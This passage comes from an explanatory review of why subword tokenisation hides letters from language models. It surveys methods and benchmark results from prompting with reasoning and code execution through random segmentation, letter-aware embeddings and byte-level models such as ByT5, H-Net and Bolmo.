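| Gemma 2 9B | 11.0% | 10.2% | 51.0% |

A general request to reason barely helped, and it made GPT-3.5 worse. Deletion was easier from the start, so GPT-3.5 gained much less on it, rising from 90.3% with four examples to 94.8%.

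When Xiong and colleagues tested each stage separately, without solved examples, spelling was the most accurate at 99.3%, followed by editing at 89.6% and joining at 63.6%. In some errors, the model turned the result back into a real word, writing "movies" instead of "moviesq". In others, it stopped editing too early, changing only the first a in "data" to give "dxta" instead of "dxtx".

Since the model writes the letters itself, it must already have learned them. Writing them out puts that knowledge into the text, where later steps can use it. It also breaks the task into smaller steps, so we can't tell from the gain which change mattered more. Visible letters do seem to help by themselves. When Xiong and colleagues put spaces between a word's letters in the prompt, the probability of the correct first output token rose by a median of 143%.

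The letters have to come before the answer, though. Asked whether "hello" contains an a, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes, then went through the letters and correctly noted that none of them was an a, and finally concluded that the a was the fifth letter. Gemma 2 9B spelled 97.4% of 814 single-token words correctly, but for some letters its false reports that a word contained the letter outnumbered its correct ones by more than ten to one. (Rare letters inflate this ratio, because few words give the model a chance to be right.)

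Reasoning models often spell words out unprompted. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a subword model with 27 billion parameters scored 75.2% on CUTE when it answered directly and 89.4% when it reasoned first. A version converted to read bytes scored 84.0% without reasoning, so reasoning raised the subword model's score more than converting it to bytes did. Reasoning also has drawbacks, as the token counts in SubTokenTest and the palindrome errors in *SyntaxBench* showed.

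### Recutting the input

Another option at answer time is to split the input into single letters without changing the model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and asked it to count the most common letter in words that are normally single tokens. Its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. But when they split the CUTE questions this way, its score fell from 68.0% to 52.7%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell from 70.0% to 61.2%.

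Part of the drop may come from CUTE's word-level tasks, which do not benefit from separate letters. The models also seem to treat the unusual tokens as misspelled text. Versions without instruction training imitated the apparent misspellings, producing phrases such as "I aam glade tio hear", while instruction-tuned versions replied in normal English. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models turn separate letters back into words. Recutting supplies the letters, but the models have had almost no training in using them in that form.

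### Letting a program do the work

A model that can run code can reverse "petals" by writing a one-line program that contains the word and reverses it. To put the word into the program, the model only has to repeat the tokens petal + s, which requires no knowledge of their spelling. The computer stores the text as characters, so the program can reverse them directly. The model still has to pass on the right string, because if it writes "pedals", the program will reverse that instead.

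*StringLLM* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and answers written as programs on 1,511 string tasks, such as taking every fourth character. The strings were sentences in many languages, hashes (strings of letters and digits that computers use as fingerprints of data) or random characters. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o and of people allowed to use the programming language Python.

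| Method | Sentences | Hashes | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 43.1% | 48.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 50.1% | 52.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o, program | 69.2% | 68.0% | 49.1% |
| People with Python | 98.1% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

Programs helped GPT-4o much less with random strings. These strings contain quotation marks, backslashes and other symbols that have special meaning in code, so a small copying error can change the string or stop the program from working. People didn't have this trouble with random strings, which suggests the tasks themselves weren't the problem.

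Models can learn to write better programs for letter-level tasks. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on correct Python solutions, its average accuracy with programs rose from 26.1% to 82.6%, while its scores on three general benchmarks fell by an average of only 1.35 points. These results are for 2024 models, but the method still provides limited evidence about why models fail. Because the program does all the letter work, its success can't show whether the model would have failed without it because tokens hide the letters or because the model reasons poorly.

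### Cutting the training text at random

Ordinary text gives models some evidence about spelling because tokenisers cut related strings in different ways. Developers can add more such evidence by varying the cuts on purpose. Kudo introduced this method as subword regularisation. Each time a sentence comes up in training, the tokeniser draws one of its possible segmentations at random instead of always using the best one. If it considers the l best candidates, the chance of drawing candidate i is

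P(xᵢ)^α / (P(x₁)^α + P(x₂)^α + … + P(x_l)^α)

Here P is the product of the piece probabilities, and α controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable candidate. In the invented vocabulary, the three most probable segmentations of "petals" are petal+s, pet+als and pet+al+s, with products of 8 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁷. With α = 1, the tokeniser would choose petal+s 93% of the time. With α = 0.1, one of the values Kudo used, the chances are about 42%, 32% and 27% respectively.

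A translation model then has to produce the same translation whether it sees petal+s or pet+als, so it learns that the two sequences stand for the same word. It doesn't necessarily learn the letters from this. To learn those, some splits have to produce single letters, or the pieces have to recur in enough combinations for the model to learn what they share.

*BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) adapts the idea to BPE, which has no probabilities to sample from. Its tokeniser applies the usual merges but, at every step, skips each possible merge with 10% probability. "Unrelated", normally a single token in the paper's example, can become un + relat + ed, un + rel + ated or u + n + relate + d. The tokeniser skips merges only during training.

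BPE-dropout beat ordinary BPE in all twelve translation comparisons, by up to 2.4 points on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. It helped more when the input contained spelling mistakes. From German to English, the gain rose from 1.5 points on normal text to 2.3 on text in which about one word in ten had a wrong, missing or extra letter, although the model had never trained on such errors.

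BPE-dropout also made the embeddings reflect spelling more closely. With ordinary BPE, the nearest neighbours of the token "comptroll" included "icial" and "yugosl", while with BPE-dropout they included "comptroller", "troll" and "controll". Across the vocabulary, the share of four-letter sequences in a token's neighbours that also occurred in the token itself rose from 18% to 29%. However, none of these tests required the model to spell or rearrange letters.

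The main drawback of BPE-dropout is slower training. It makes the training text about 25% longer in tokens, and most models needed more training batches, in one case 100,000 instead of 39,000. Translation took only about 3% longer. The benefit shrinks as the training data grows. With 16 million English–French sentence pairs, random cuts in the English input alone raised the score by 0.45 points, but random cuts in both languages lowered it by 0.7.

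### StochasTok

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested random cuts directly on letter tasks. The procedure starts from the normal tokens. In each round, it picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two other tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string. One round could turn petal + s into pet + al + s, and a later round could split "al". A round that picks a single letter, such as "s", changes nothing. The number of rounds is about a tenth of the number of tokens in the text.

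Each round adds at most one token, so the text grows by no more than 10%. The method works with any tokeniser and never produces a token outside the model's vocabulary. Developers can therefore use it on a model they have already trained.

Sims and colleagues pre-trained models with 50 million parameters on ordinary, BPE-dropout or StochasTok tokens. They then fine-tuned all of them with ordinary tokens on the same multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words has the most n's, contains "ec" or is the longest. The StochasTok model soon answered almost perfectly. The model pre-trained on ordinary tokens never reached high accuracy, and BPE-dropout gave only part of the benefit. The results were similar on letter tasks adapted from CUTE and in a model with 275 million parameters. StochasTok didn't lower scores on standard language benchmarks.

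All the models had the same practice on the questions, and the letters were equally hidden from all of them in the test, so neither factor can explain the difference. The StochasTok model must have learned something about what its tokens contain during pre-training, and the standard model failed largely because it lacked this information. Hidden letters are therefore an obstacle for small models, which learn spelling late or not at all without a method like StochasTok.

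The test was easy in other respects. The training and test questions used the same 1,000 common words, and the model chose answers instead of writing them, even on the CUTE tasks, which were converted to multiple choice. A model could pass with much less precise knowledge than it would need to write "thexrex".

Sims and colleagues also trained an already trained GPT-2 for another 7,000 steps on randomly split text, after which it learned the letter questions far better. The same amount of extra training on ordinary tokens had no effect. Training on random splits also made a model less sensitive to how its prompt was split into tokens. Given the opening "The chef sighed and put the" split in six different ways, the StochasTok model continued with "dish on the table" for five of them, while the standard model wrote something different each time.

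### Adding letters to the embedding

Random splitting gives a model indirect evidence, whereas a change to the embedding layer can supply the letters themselves. Rabe, Clymo and Dong, in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, published such a change in January 2026. (It has no connection with the SpellingBee probe.) The model keeps its ordinary table with one row per token and gains a second table with a row for each of the 256 possible bytes. For a token t with bytes b₁, b₂, … it computes

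e_chars(t) = (1/α) × [R₁e(b₁) + R₂e(b₂) + … + R₁₆e(b₁₆)]

e_bee(t) = ½ × [e_tok(t) + e_chars(t)]

The first line adds up the embeddings of the token's first 16 bytes, padding shorter tokens with empty bytes. R is a rotation that depends on the byte's position in the token. Without it, "petal", "plate" and "pleat" would all have the same sum. The constant α keeps the sum at about the same size as the ordinary embedding e_tok, and the second line averages the two. The number of tokens and the rest of the model stay the same, so the extra computation is negligible.

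Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with the letters and one without, on the same text in the same order. The models ranged from about 40 million to 800 million parameters. Those with letters needed about 8% less computation to reach a given prediction error. The researchers also tested the largest pair on spelling, with three solved examples in each prompt.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With letters |
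|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reverse a word | 0% | 0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled, so missing letter information was part of the problem. But the model still miscounted nearly three times out of four, even though its input encoded every letter of these short words. In the reversal task, both models wrote the word forwards. Neither was fine-tuned on such tasks, so little in their training taught them what to do with the letters.

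Most of the 8% saving, however, must come from something about the extra embeddings other than correct spelling. Rabe and colleagues shuffled the spelling table, so that "petal" might get the letters of "Tuesday". The correct table had lowered the prediction error on ordinary text from 2.912 to 2.897, and the shuffled one still lowered it to 2.901, almost three quarters of the gain. This makes the saving easier to reconcile with Itzhak and Levy's finding that starting from spelling-aware embeddings made almost no difference to RoBERTa's predictions. The shuffled test measured only prediction error, so it doesn't cast doubt on the gain in counting.

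### Teaching T5 where its letters are

Spelling Bee Embeddings put letters into the input and leave the model to find a use for them. Huang and colleagues, in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models*, instead used a method called type-level interchange intervention training. They trained T5-small, the 60-million-parameter version of T5, to store each letter in a fixed place and use it from there. For the reversal task, the method works as follows:

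1. Write down a simple procedure with one variable per letter. For the input "abc", the variables are a, b and c, and the procedure outputs them in reverse, as "cba".
2. Assign each variable a place in the network. The encoder has 512 numbers for each token. After the first layer, the first 16 numbers should represent the token's first letter, the next 16 its second letter, and so on for up to 16 letters. The other 256 numbers remain free for other information.
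3. Run the network on "abc" and on a second input, "def". Copy the 16 numbers for d over the 16 numbers for c.
4. Work out what the procedure would output after the same swap. With d in place of c, the answer is "dba". Train the network to produce this answer.

The training objective adds the error on these swaps to the ordinary error on the task:

total error = error on "abc" → "cba" + error on the swapped input → "dba"

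The network can get the swaps right consistently only if the copied numbers identify the letter d. Because a letter can move to any other letter's place, the network also has to represent d the same way wherever it occurs, which is what "type-level" means in the method's name.

Huang and colleagues add a step for tokens that never occurred in fine-tuning. They average the 16 numbers for each letter over 2,000 training examples, look up the new token's letters in the vocabulary list, and insert the corresponding averages into the network. The letters therefore come from that list, not from anything T5 has learned about the token.

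The table compares this method with ordinary T5-small, T5-small given separate letters, and the byte-level ByT5-small. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether the input's tokens occurred in fine-tuning. In unscrambling, any valid English anagram counted as correct.

| Model | Unscramble, seen | Unscramble, unseen | Reverse, unseen | Correct a misspelled word, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 97.8% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 63.2% |
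| T5 with letter swaps | 99.0% | 72.6% | 28.0% | 63.9% |
| T5, letters in input | 99.5% | 73.0% | 17.9% | 82.1% |
| T5, letters in input and output | 97.7% | 71.2% | 97.3% | 77.4% |
| ByT5 | 99.2% | 74.7% | 99.1% | 80.1% |

The unscrambling results are the clearest evidence so far that subword tokens limit T5 by hiding letters. Giving the same model separate letters as input raised its accuracy on unseen tokens from 2.9% to 73.0%, with the same task and answer format. The letter-swap method did almost as well with subword tokens. The remaining failures, about a quarter of the words, must have other causes too, since ByT5 made nearly as many errors.

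These figures don't directly explain why T5 scored only 3.7% on Rozner and colleagues' word-initial disjoint split, because Huang and colleagues held back tokens that occur in the jumbles, whereas Rozner and colleagues held back groups of answers. But in both studies, T5 did well on familiar material and almost completely failed when the test excluded it.

Reversal depends as much on how the output is tokenised as on how the input is. When only the input was split into letters, T5 reversed just 17.9% of strings with unseen tokens, because writing the answer in subword tokens still required information about their spelling. When it could also write single letters, it reversed 97.3%. The same change raised the letter-swap method's accuracy from 28.0% to 87.7%.

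GPT-3's results were less consistent. Hyphens between the letters raised its accuracy on reversal from 46.4% to 75.8%, but lowered it on unscrambling from 50.8% to 16.2%. The prompts with hyphens contained 25 solved examples instead of 50, and GPT-3 had to hyphenate its answers as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that separating the letters made it harder for GPT-3 to use what it had learned about words in pre-training.

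Subword tokens had an advantage when a task depended on meaning as well as letters. In one test, the models had to correct misspellings that were ambiguous without the rest of the sentence, such as "actuall", which could stand for "actual" or "actually". T5 with letter swaps got 46.6% right, compared with 36.6% for ordinary T5 and 33.7% for ByT5. Training T5 with letter swaps took 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while training ByT5 took four times as long. Once trained, T5 with letter swaps needed no more computation to run than ordinary T5.

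## Models that read bytes instead of subwords

Developers can also drop the subword vocabulary and have the model read bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, while a letter in most other scripts takes two or more. The word "petals" becomes 112, 101, 116, 97, 108, 115, and "etalps" becomes the same six numbers in another order.

Byte values are as arbitrary as token numbers, but a model has only 256 of them to learn. It can then compare the letters of two strings without knowing how thousands of separate tokens are spelled. The drawback is that the input is much longer than it would be with subword tokens.

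### ByT5, the byte-level counterpart of T5

In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of bytes by changing an existing model as little as they could. They started from mT5, a version of T5 for more than 100 languages, so mT5 is a fairer comparison for ByT5 than the English T5. ByT5 keeps T5's encoder and decoder, its text-to-text format and its training task of restoring missing text.

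ByT5 differs from mT5 in three ways. First, it replaces the SentencePiece vocabulary with 256 byte values and three special symbols. It also has no clean-up step, so it receives the line breaks and curly brackets that T5 loses. Second, the gaps in its training text are about 20 bytes long instead of three tokens, because a three-byte gap would often be part of a single word and too easy to fill. Third, its encoder has three times as many layers as its decoder, whereas mT5's encoder and decoder are equally deep.

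ByT5's deeper encoder probably makes up for the missing embedding table. T5 can look up an embedding for "petal", but ByT5 has to identify the word from its five bytes. When Xue and colleagues tested byte-level models with encoders and decoders of equal depth, the models did worse on all three tasks, despite having slightly more parameters. A deeper encoder also helped mT5, but much less.

Dropping the table also frees many parameters. In mT5-Base, the vocabulary takes up 66% of the 582 million parameters, compared with 0.1% in ByT5-Base. Xue and colleagues used the freed parameters to make ByT5's layers twice as wide. The two models are therefore the same size, but ByT5 does more computation at each position.

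ByT5 was far better at tasks that depend on the letters of a word. The table compares the smallest versions (300 million parameters) with the largest (12.9 billion).

| Task | mT5, smallest | mT5, largest | ByT5, smallest | ByT5, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a word's pronunciation (% of words wrong) | 54.0 | 40.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Convert Latin letters to a South Asian script (% of characters wrong) | 20.7 | 16.6 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
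| Inflect a word, such as "eat" to "ate" (% correct) | 66.5 | 78.0 | 88.3 | 90.9 |

The smallest ByT5 beats an mT5 with 43 times as many parameters on all three tasks. Extra size helps mT5, but not nearly enough to make up for subword tokens hiding the letters.

ByT5 was also less affected by odd spelling. When Xue and colleagues randomly capitalised letters in both the training and test text, mT5-Large's score fell by 25.7 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while ByT5-Large's fell by 1.5. On two standard collections of English tasks, ByT5 did better than mT5 at the two smallest model sizes and slightly worse at the other three.

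### The cost of longer sequences

mT5's tokeniser averages 4.1 bytes per token, with a range from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. ByT5 therefore needs about four times as many positions for the same text. Xue and colleagues trained both models for the same number of steps on sequences of 1,024 positions, so ByT5 got only about a quarter as much text. Its training still took about 33% longer, because its wider layers need roughly 1.2 times as many operations per sequence. To get through as much text as mT5, it would have needed about 4.1 × 1.2, or five times, as much computation.

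Long texts make this worse because attention compares every position with every other. Four times as many positions mean about 16 times as many comparisons.

ByT5's speed relative to mT5 depends on the task. It was about as fast at writing pronunciations, but 3.7 to 6.4 times slower at summarising documents and 6.4 to 9.5 times slower at judging pairs of sentences. In fine-tuning, ByT5-Large needed 4.5 times as many steps as mT5-Large to reach its best score on summaries, but only 40% as many on converting words between scripts. For a task on single words, such as unscrambling, a byte-level model should take little extra time to run.

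### Drawing words with T5 and ByT5

When an image generator with T5's encoder misspells a word, the cause could be missing spelling information or poor drawing. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues trained five image generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps, changing only the encoder that processes the prompt. Two used T5 encoders, two used ByT5 encoders, and the fifth combined the output of the largest T5 encoder with that of a small ByT5 encoder.

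Each model had to draw a sign showing a given word. The test used 500 words, 100 from each of WikiSpell's five frequency bands, and four pictures per word. Text-recognition software read the signs, and a picture counted as correct only if the whole word matched, regardless of capitalisation.

The character-aware models drew words more accurately than the T5 models, by at least 25 percentage points for the most common words and at least 30 for the rarest. They also beat a version of Imagen that had trained 6.6 times longer, by at least 15 points for the most common words and at least 30 for the rarest. The true gap may be larger, because the software that marked the pictures made more mistakes on ByT5's. In a hand-checked sample, 34% of the ByT5-XXL pictures that it marked wrong were right, compared with 9% for T5-XXL.

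The pattern of errors also suggests that the T5 encoders lack spelling information. For at least 10% of the most common words, the T5 models misspelled the word in all four pictures, which the ByT5 models never did. If the encoder supplied the spelling and the errors came only from drawing, a model should sometimes get the word right. The ByT5 models still occasionally dropped, repeated or merged letters, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the part of the model that generates the image.

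The encoders also differ in size and training text. ByT5-XXL's encoder has 9.0 billion parameters and T5-XXL's has 4.6 billion, but size can't explain the result, because ByT5-XL showed the gains too, with an encoder of only 2.6 billion. ByT5 was trained on far less English than T5, which should have put it at a disadvantage. The combined model is the cleanest comparison, because it keeps the whole T5-XXL encoder and adds a ByT5 encoder only 4.8% as large. It also drew words far better than T5-XXL alone.

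The combined model also avoided the pure ByT5 models' weakness in following general prompts. When people compared pictures for 200 such prompts, they judged T5-XXL's picture a better match than ByT5's on 60% of them. The ByT5 models more often left out an object or used the wrong colour. Liu and colleagues suggest that ByT5 may understand English less well because it was trained on less English text, or that the models needed a different setting for how closely to follow the prompt. The difference between the combined model and T5-XXL was too small to be significant.

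### Grouping bytes into patches

Most recent byte-level models try to avoid the cost of long sequences by doing most of their work on groups of bytes, called patches. Three examples from 2025 are BLT (Byte Latent Transformer), H-Net and Bolmo. They all follow roughly the same steps:

1. Turn each byte into an embedding, and let a small network add information from the surrounding bytes.
2. Decide where one patch ends and the next begins.
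3. Combine the bytes of each patch into a single list of numbers.
4. Run the large central model on the patches. This is where most of the computation happens.
5. Pass the results back to the individual bytes, and let a second small network predict the next byte.

If "petals" forms one patch, the central model handles it in one position instead of six. A patch resembles a token, but the model builds each patch's representation from its letters instead of looking it up in a table, so it needs no fixed list of patches.

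The three models differ mainly in how they choose the boundaries. BLT uses a separate small model to estimate how hard the next byte is to predict, and starts a new patch where the difficulty jumps. The letter after "peta" is easy to guess, but the first letter of the following word is not. H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. It compares each byte's internal representation with the previous byte's and tends to cut where they differ. It can also combine chunks into larger ones. In an example from Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, published in October 2026, H-Net first cuts "The end of tokens" into four words and then joins the first three into one chunk.

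Bolmo looks one byte ahead. Minixhofer and colleagues explain why with the word "flowerbed". A good place to cut is after "flower", but a model that has read only that far can't tell whether the word will continue as "flowers" or "flowerbed". If it waits for the b, it can no longer cut before it. Bolmo calculates a score for a boundary after byte t from that byte and the next:

score = ½ × [1 − cos(W₁e(t+1), W₂e(t))]

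Here e(t) is the internal representation of byte t, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned numbers. The cosine ranges from −1, when the two results point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Bolmo cuts the text wherever the score passes a threshold. This only works on existing text, so when Bolmo writes, it predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends there, which means choosing among 512 options instead of 256.

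Cartesia, which developed H-Net, reports that H-Nets with one level of grouping were up to three to five times as efficient with computation as ordinary tokenised models. It also reports that a larger H-Net with two levels used a tenth of the computation and data to match an open model with 3 billion parameters.

These figures measure language modelling in general, and efficiency there doesn't guarantee skill with letters. Minixhofer and colleagues tested two earlier H-Nets with 1.3 and 1.6 billion parameters, which scored 17.4% and 24.2% on CUTE. OLMo 2, a subword model of similar size, scored 27.5%.

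### Converting a subword model to bytes

Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch is expensive, so Minixhofer and colleagues converted a finished subword model in two stages. They used Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as the central model of the byte-level Bolmo.

In the first stage, they froze Olmo 3 and trained only the new parts around it to imitate the original tokeniser and vocabulary. The boundary predictor learned to cut where the tokeniser would, and soon agreed with it more than 99% of the time. The first small network learned to produce patches that had the same effect on Olmo 3's early layers as the original token embeddings. The second learned to give each patch the probability that Olmo 3 gave the matching token. This stage used 9.8 billion tokens of text.

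In the second stage, they trained the whole model on another 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text so that the central model could learn to use the letters. That is less than 1% of the text typically used to train a model.

Bolmo still uses the old token embeddings. At each byte, it adds the embedding of the longest vocabulary entry that ends there. If "petal" is in the vocabulary, the model receives that token's embedding along with the byte for l. Like the image generator with two encoders, it gets both letters and ready-made information about words. Minixhofer and colleagues found that a larger first network could replace these embeddings, but it needs more computation to run.

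Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3, and it would be faster than Olmo 3 if its patches averaged about 6.6 bytes. Developers can transfer later improvements from the subword model to Bolmo. Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) reports that adding the weight changes from Olmo 3's instruction training to Bolmo raised its score on following instructions from 31.1% to 67.4% without further training. The instruction-trained Olmo 3 scored 66.9%.

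Bolmo lost some general ability in the conversion. It averaged 48.9% on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.3% for Olmo 3. But Olmo 3 also dropped, to 49.8%, when it kept its subword tokens and was trained further on the same data, so most of the loss came from the extra training rather than the switch to bytes. The work appeared in *Nature* in October 2026 as "Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes", according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news item from LMU Munich, one of the universities involved.

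### How much of Bolmo's gain came from bytes?

Bolmo scored far higher than Olmo 3 on letter tasks, but its training data included exercises for them. Minixhofer and colleagues generated these exercises in the style of CUTE, such as spelling words and reversing or swapping their letters, from 150,000 words that don't appear in the CUTE test. The exercises totalled 75 million tokens, about 0.04% of the data. Comparing Bolmo with a version of Olmo 3 that was trained further on the same data makes it possible to separate the effect of the data from the effect of reading bytes.

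| Model | CUTE | EXECUTE (several languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 56.9% | 55.1% |
| Olmo 3, trained further on Bolmo's data | 72.9% | 69.2% |
| Bolmo | 78.6% | 71.6% |

On CUTE, the total gain of 21.7 points splits as follows:

78.6 − 56.9 = (72.9 − 56.9) + (78.6 − 72.9) = 16.0 + 5.7

About 74% of the gain came with the training data and 26% with the switch to bytes. On EXECUTE, the shares were 85% and 15%, even though the training exercises were all in English. Ai2 correctly announced that Bolmo improved on Olmo 3 by nearly twenty points on the average of the two benchmarks, but a subword model trained on the same exercises gained 15 of those points.

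The 5.7-point gain still removes about a fifth of the errors that the further-trained Olmo 3 made. It may slightly overstate the effect of reading bytes, because Bolmo's new parts had an extra stage of training on data that included the exercises.

The split would also look different if the bytes had been added before the exercises, because the bytes alone would probably have added little. Minixhofer and colleagues didn't report a score for a fully trained Bolmo without the exercises, but they observed that byte-level models didn't learn these skills in such a short training run unless the data included the exercises.

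Two other byte-level models, BLT and EvaByte, scored 52.3% and 50.8% on CUTE, both below the original Olmo 3. EvaByte reads bytes without grouping them into patches, so patches can't be the only reason for the low scores. Minixhofer and colleagues suggest that Olmo 3 had probably trained on much more text and learned about letters that way. The three models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show how BLT or EvaByte would have done with subwords.

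### Pure bytes, patches and subwords on equal terms

In September 2026, Edman and Fraser made the comparison fairer by training all their models from scratch on the same English text. The larger models had 24 layers and a width of 1,024, and were trained on up to 4 billion words. One read bytes throughout, one used subwords, and the rest were hierarchical, with some layers working on single bytes and others on whole words. The hierarchical models grouped bytes into words by splitting the text at spaces.

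Each model then got 500 training examples for each CUTE task, in one of two ways. "Pure" training used only these examples, to find the best the model could do. In "diluted" training, the examples made up 1% of the data and the rest was ordinary text, which is closer to how developers train real models. Edman and Fraser left out CUTE's similarity tasks because there was no training data for them.

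The table shows a selection of the 24-layer models, with speeds relative to the pure byte model.

| Model | Pure training | Diluted training | Training speed | Running speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes in every layer | 97.5% | 55.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 word-level layers, placed late | 91.7% | 51.2% | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| 18 word-level layers, spread out | 91.8% | 44.3% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| 18 word-level layers, in the middle | 91.6% | 26.4% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
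| 18 word-level layers, placed early | 92.0% | 17.8% | 2.04 | 1.87 |
| Subwords | 46.4% | 33.1% | 3.21 | 3.62 |

With pure training, the byte model got almost everything right and the subword model got less than half right. Both had the same text and practice, so tokenisation seems to limit the subword model a lot. The byte model also does much more computation on each word, which could account for some of its lead. But the models with 18 word-level layers train twice as fast as the byte model and still scored over 91%, so extra computation is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

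With diluted training, the byte model's score fell to 55.8%. Hidden letters can't explain the drop, because the model receives every letter. It was also no better at swapping words (21.7%) than at swapping letters (25.3%). It probably hadn't learned to carry out the operations reliably when practice was such a small part of its training.

Three hierarchical models did worse than the subword model after diluted training, including the last two in the table. The one whose word-level layers come early has the layout closest to BLT and Bolmo. Among the smaller models, which had 12 layers and were trained on a billion words of text, six of the eight hierarchical ones scored below the subword model when averaged over the two kinds of training. Reading bytes at the start and writing them at the end is therefore not enough if most of the layers in between work on whole words.

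Edman and Fraser traced the problem to attention. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. They took a 12-layer model in which ten layers worked on whole words and switched one of the two parts back to bytes:

| Parts of the ten layers that work on bytes | Pure training | Diluted training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward part only | 1.4% | 3.8% |
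| Attention only | 64.0% | 23.9% |
| Both (the pure byte model) | 94.0% | 31.2% |

This makes sense for tasks such as swapping two letters, in which the model has to copy each letter to the other's place. Attention can do that only if each letter has its own position. But byte-level attention slows training. The version with attention on bytes trained only 1.31 times as fast as the pure byte model, compared with 2.17 times for the version with neither part on bytes.

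For developers who lack the resources to process bytes in every layer, Edman and Fraser recommend alternating between byte-level and word-level layers. The 24-layer model with 18 word-level layers spread throughout needed less than half as much memory to train as the pure byte model. This layout also improved most with size, as its average over pure and diluted training rose by 55.4 points from the 12-layer to the 24-layer version, while the layout closest to Bolmo gained 4.1. The alternating layout may be hard to use for conversion, however, because Bolmo's method keeps the central model's layers together.

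Outside letter tasks, the byte and subword models scored about the same. On three general benchmarks, the 12-layer byte model averaged 41.2% and the subword model 42.4%, but the subword model ran 2.8 times as fast.

The largest of these models had about 400 million parameters, and subword models of that size have learned little spelling. Much larger subword models can spell almost every English word, so the 51-point gap after pure training probably shrinks as models get larger. The 27-billion-parameter model in *One Byte, One Token* gained only about nine points on CUTE from conversion to bytes, although that study used a different training method. Some of the hierarchical models might also catch up with the pure byte model with more training text.

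All the training text was English. Edman and Fraser expect similar results in other languages with Latin letters, but perhaps not in Chinese, which has far more characters and much shorter words. Cutting at spaces also wouldn't work in Chinese.
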